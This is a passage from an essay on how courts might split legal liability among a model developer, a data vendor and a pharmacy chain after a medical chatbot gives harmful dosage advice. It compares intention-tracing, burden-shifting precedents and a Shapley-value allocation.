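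Most of the responsibility now moves to the chain, though perhaps not all. The developer sells fine-tuning as a feature, so it can hardly claim that the modification was unforeseeable. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer that authorises someone else's changes to a product may still have control of it. The developer also ran this fine-tuning on its own servers. The patient could argue that the developer should have run automatic tests on the fine-tuned model before letting the chain use it. That argument would be much weaker if the chain had downloaded the weights and trained them without the developer's involvement.

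**The patient withheld a fact.** The assistant named the correct maximum dose and asked whether the patient was taking anything else. The patient answered no but was taking a cold remedy with the same ingredient, and the combined dose was twice the maximum. Little is wrong with the training here. The remaining question is whether the assistant should have explained that cold remedies count, which many people don't know. If a California jury put 70 percent of the fault on the patient and 30 percent on the chain, the patient would recover $600,000. If the assistant had explained this and the patient had ignored it, the patient would probably recover nothing.

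### Two ways to divide the bill

Courts can apply existing law to each version, but that law gives them little guidance on what percentage of liability to assign each party. Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes dividing responsibility by the layers of human intent behind a system, so that whoever chose the objective at a layer would answer for what that layer contributed.

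Assigning responsibility by tracing intentions works well when the fault lies in the reward. The developer is responsible because it chose what to reward, while the annotators were trying to follow the guidelines. The approach works fairly well for the fine-tuning, because the chain that fine-tuned the model wanted more confident answers and got them. It works badly for omissions. If the developer never included conversations about drug interactions in its safety training, there is no intention to trace, and a company could appear less responsible by keeping its goals vague. A court would have to ask what the company should have intended, which is close to asking whether it was negligent.

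Another approach is to give every contributor a share of the liability and make each one prove that its share should be smaller. American courts have done something similar. In a 1948 case, two hunters had fired carelessly and the plaintiff couldn't prove which one had hit him, so California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he hadn't. In 1980, the same court let a woman sue several makers of a harmful drug her mother had taken. Each company would be liable in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

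The court would still need a way to set the shares, and it could average the effect of each correction over the two possible orders. In the earlier example, harmful answers fell from 22 percent to 3 percent with a corrected reward, to 4 percent with corrected demonstrations, and to 2 percent with both. Suppose the vendor wrote the demonstrations and the developer chose the reward. Correcting the reward removes 19 percentage points if it happens first and 2 if it happens second, an average of 10.5. Correcting the demonstrations removes 18 points if it happens first and 1 if it happens second, an average of 9.5. The two averages add up to the full 20-point reduction, so the developer would bear 52.5 percent of the liability and the vendor 47.5 percent.

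That method, which economists call the Shapley value, is a convention for splitting a joint effect and can't show which company behaved worse. Here it seems unfair to the vendor, which may have earned a tiny fraction of the developer's revenue and had no chance to test the finished chatbot. The vendor would also struggle to prove that its share should be smaller, because the developer holds the checkpoints.

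Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes much more sense, because it can run the experiments and would have a financial reason to keep the necessary records. The patient could collect from the developer without waiting for the companies to finish arguing. The developer could then seek a contribution from the vendor or the chain, but it would have to prove what each had done wrong. Hilbert's approach is more useful here, since evidence of what each company was trying to do would help a judge decide how much of the developer's payment the others should reimburse.
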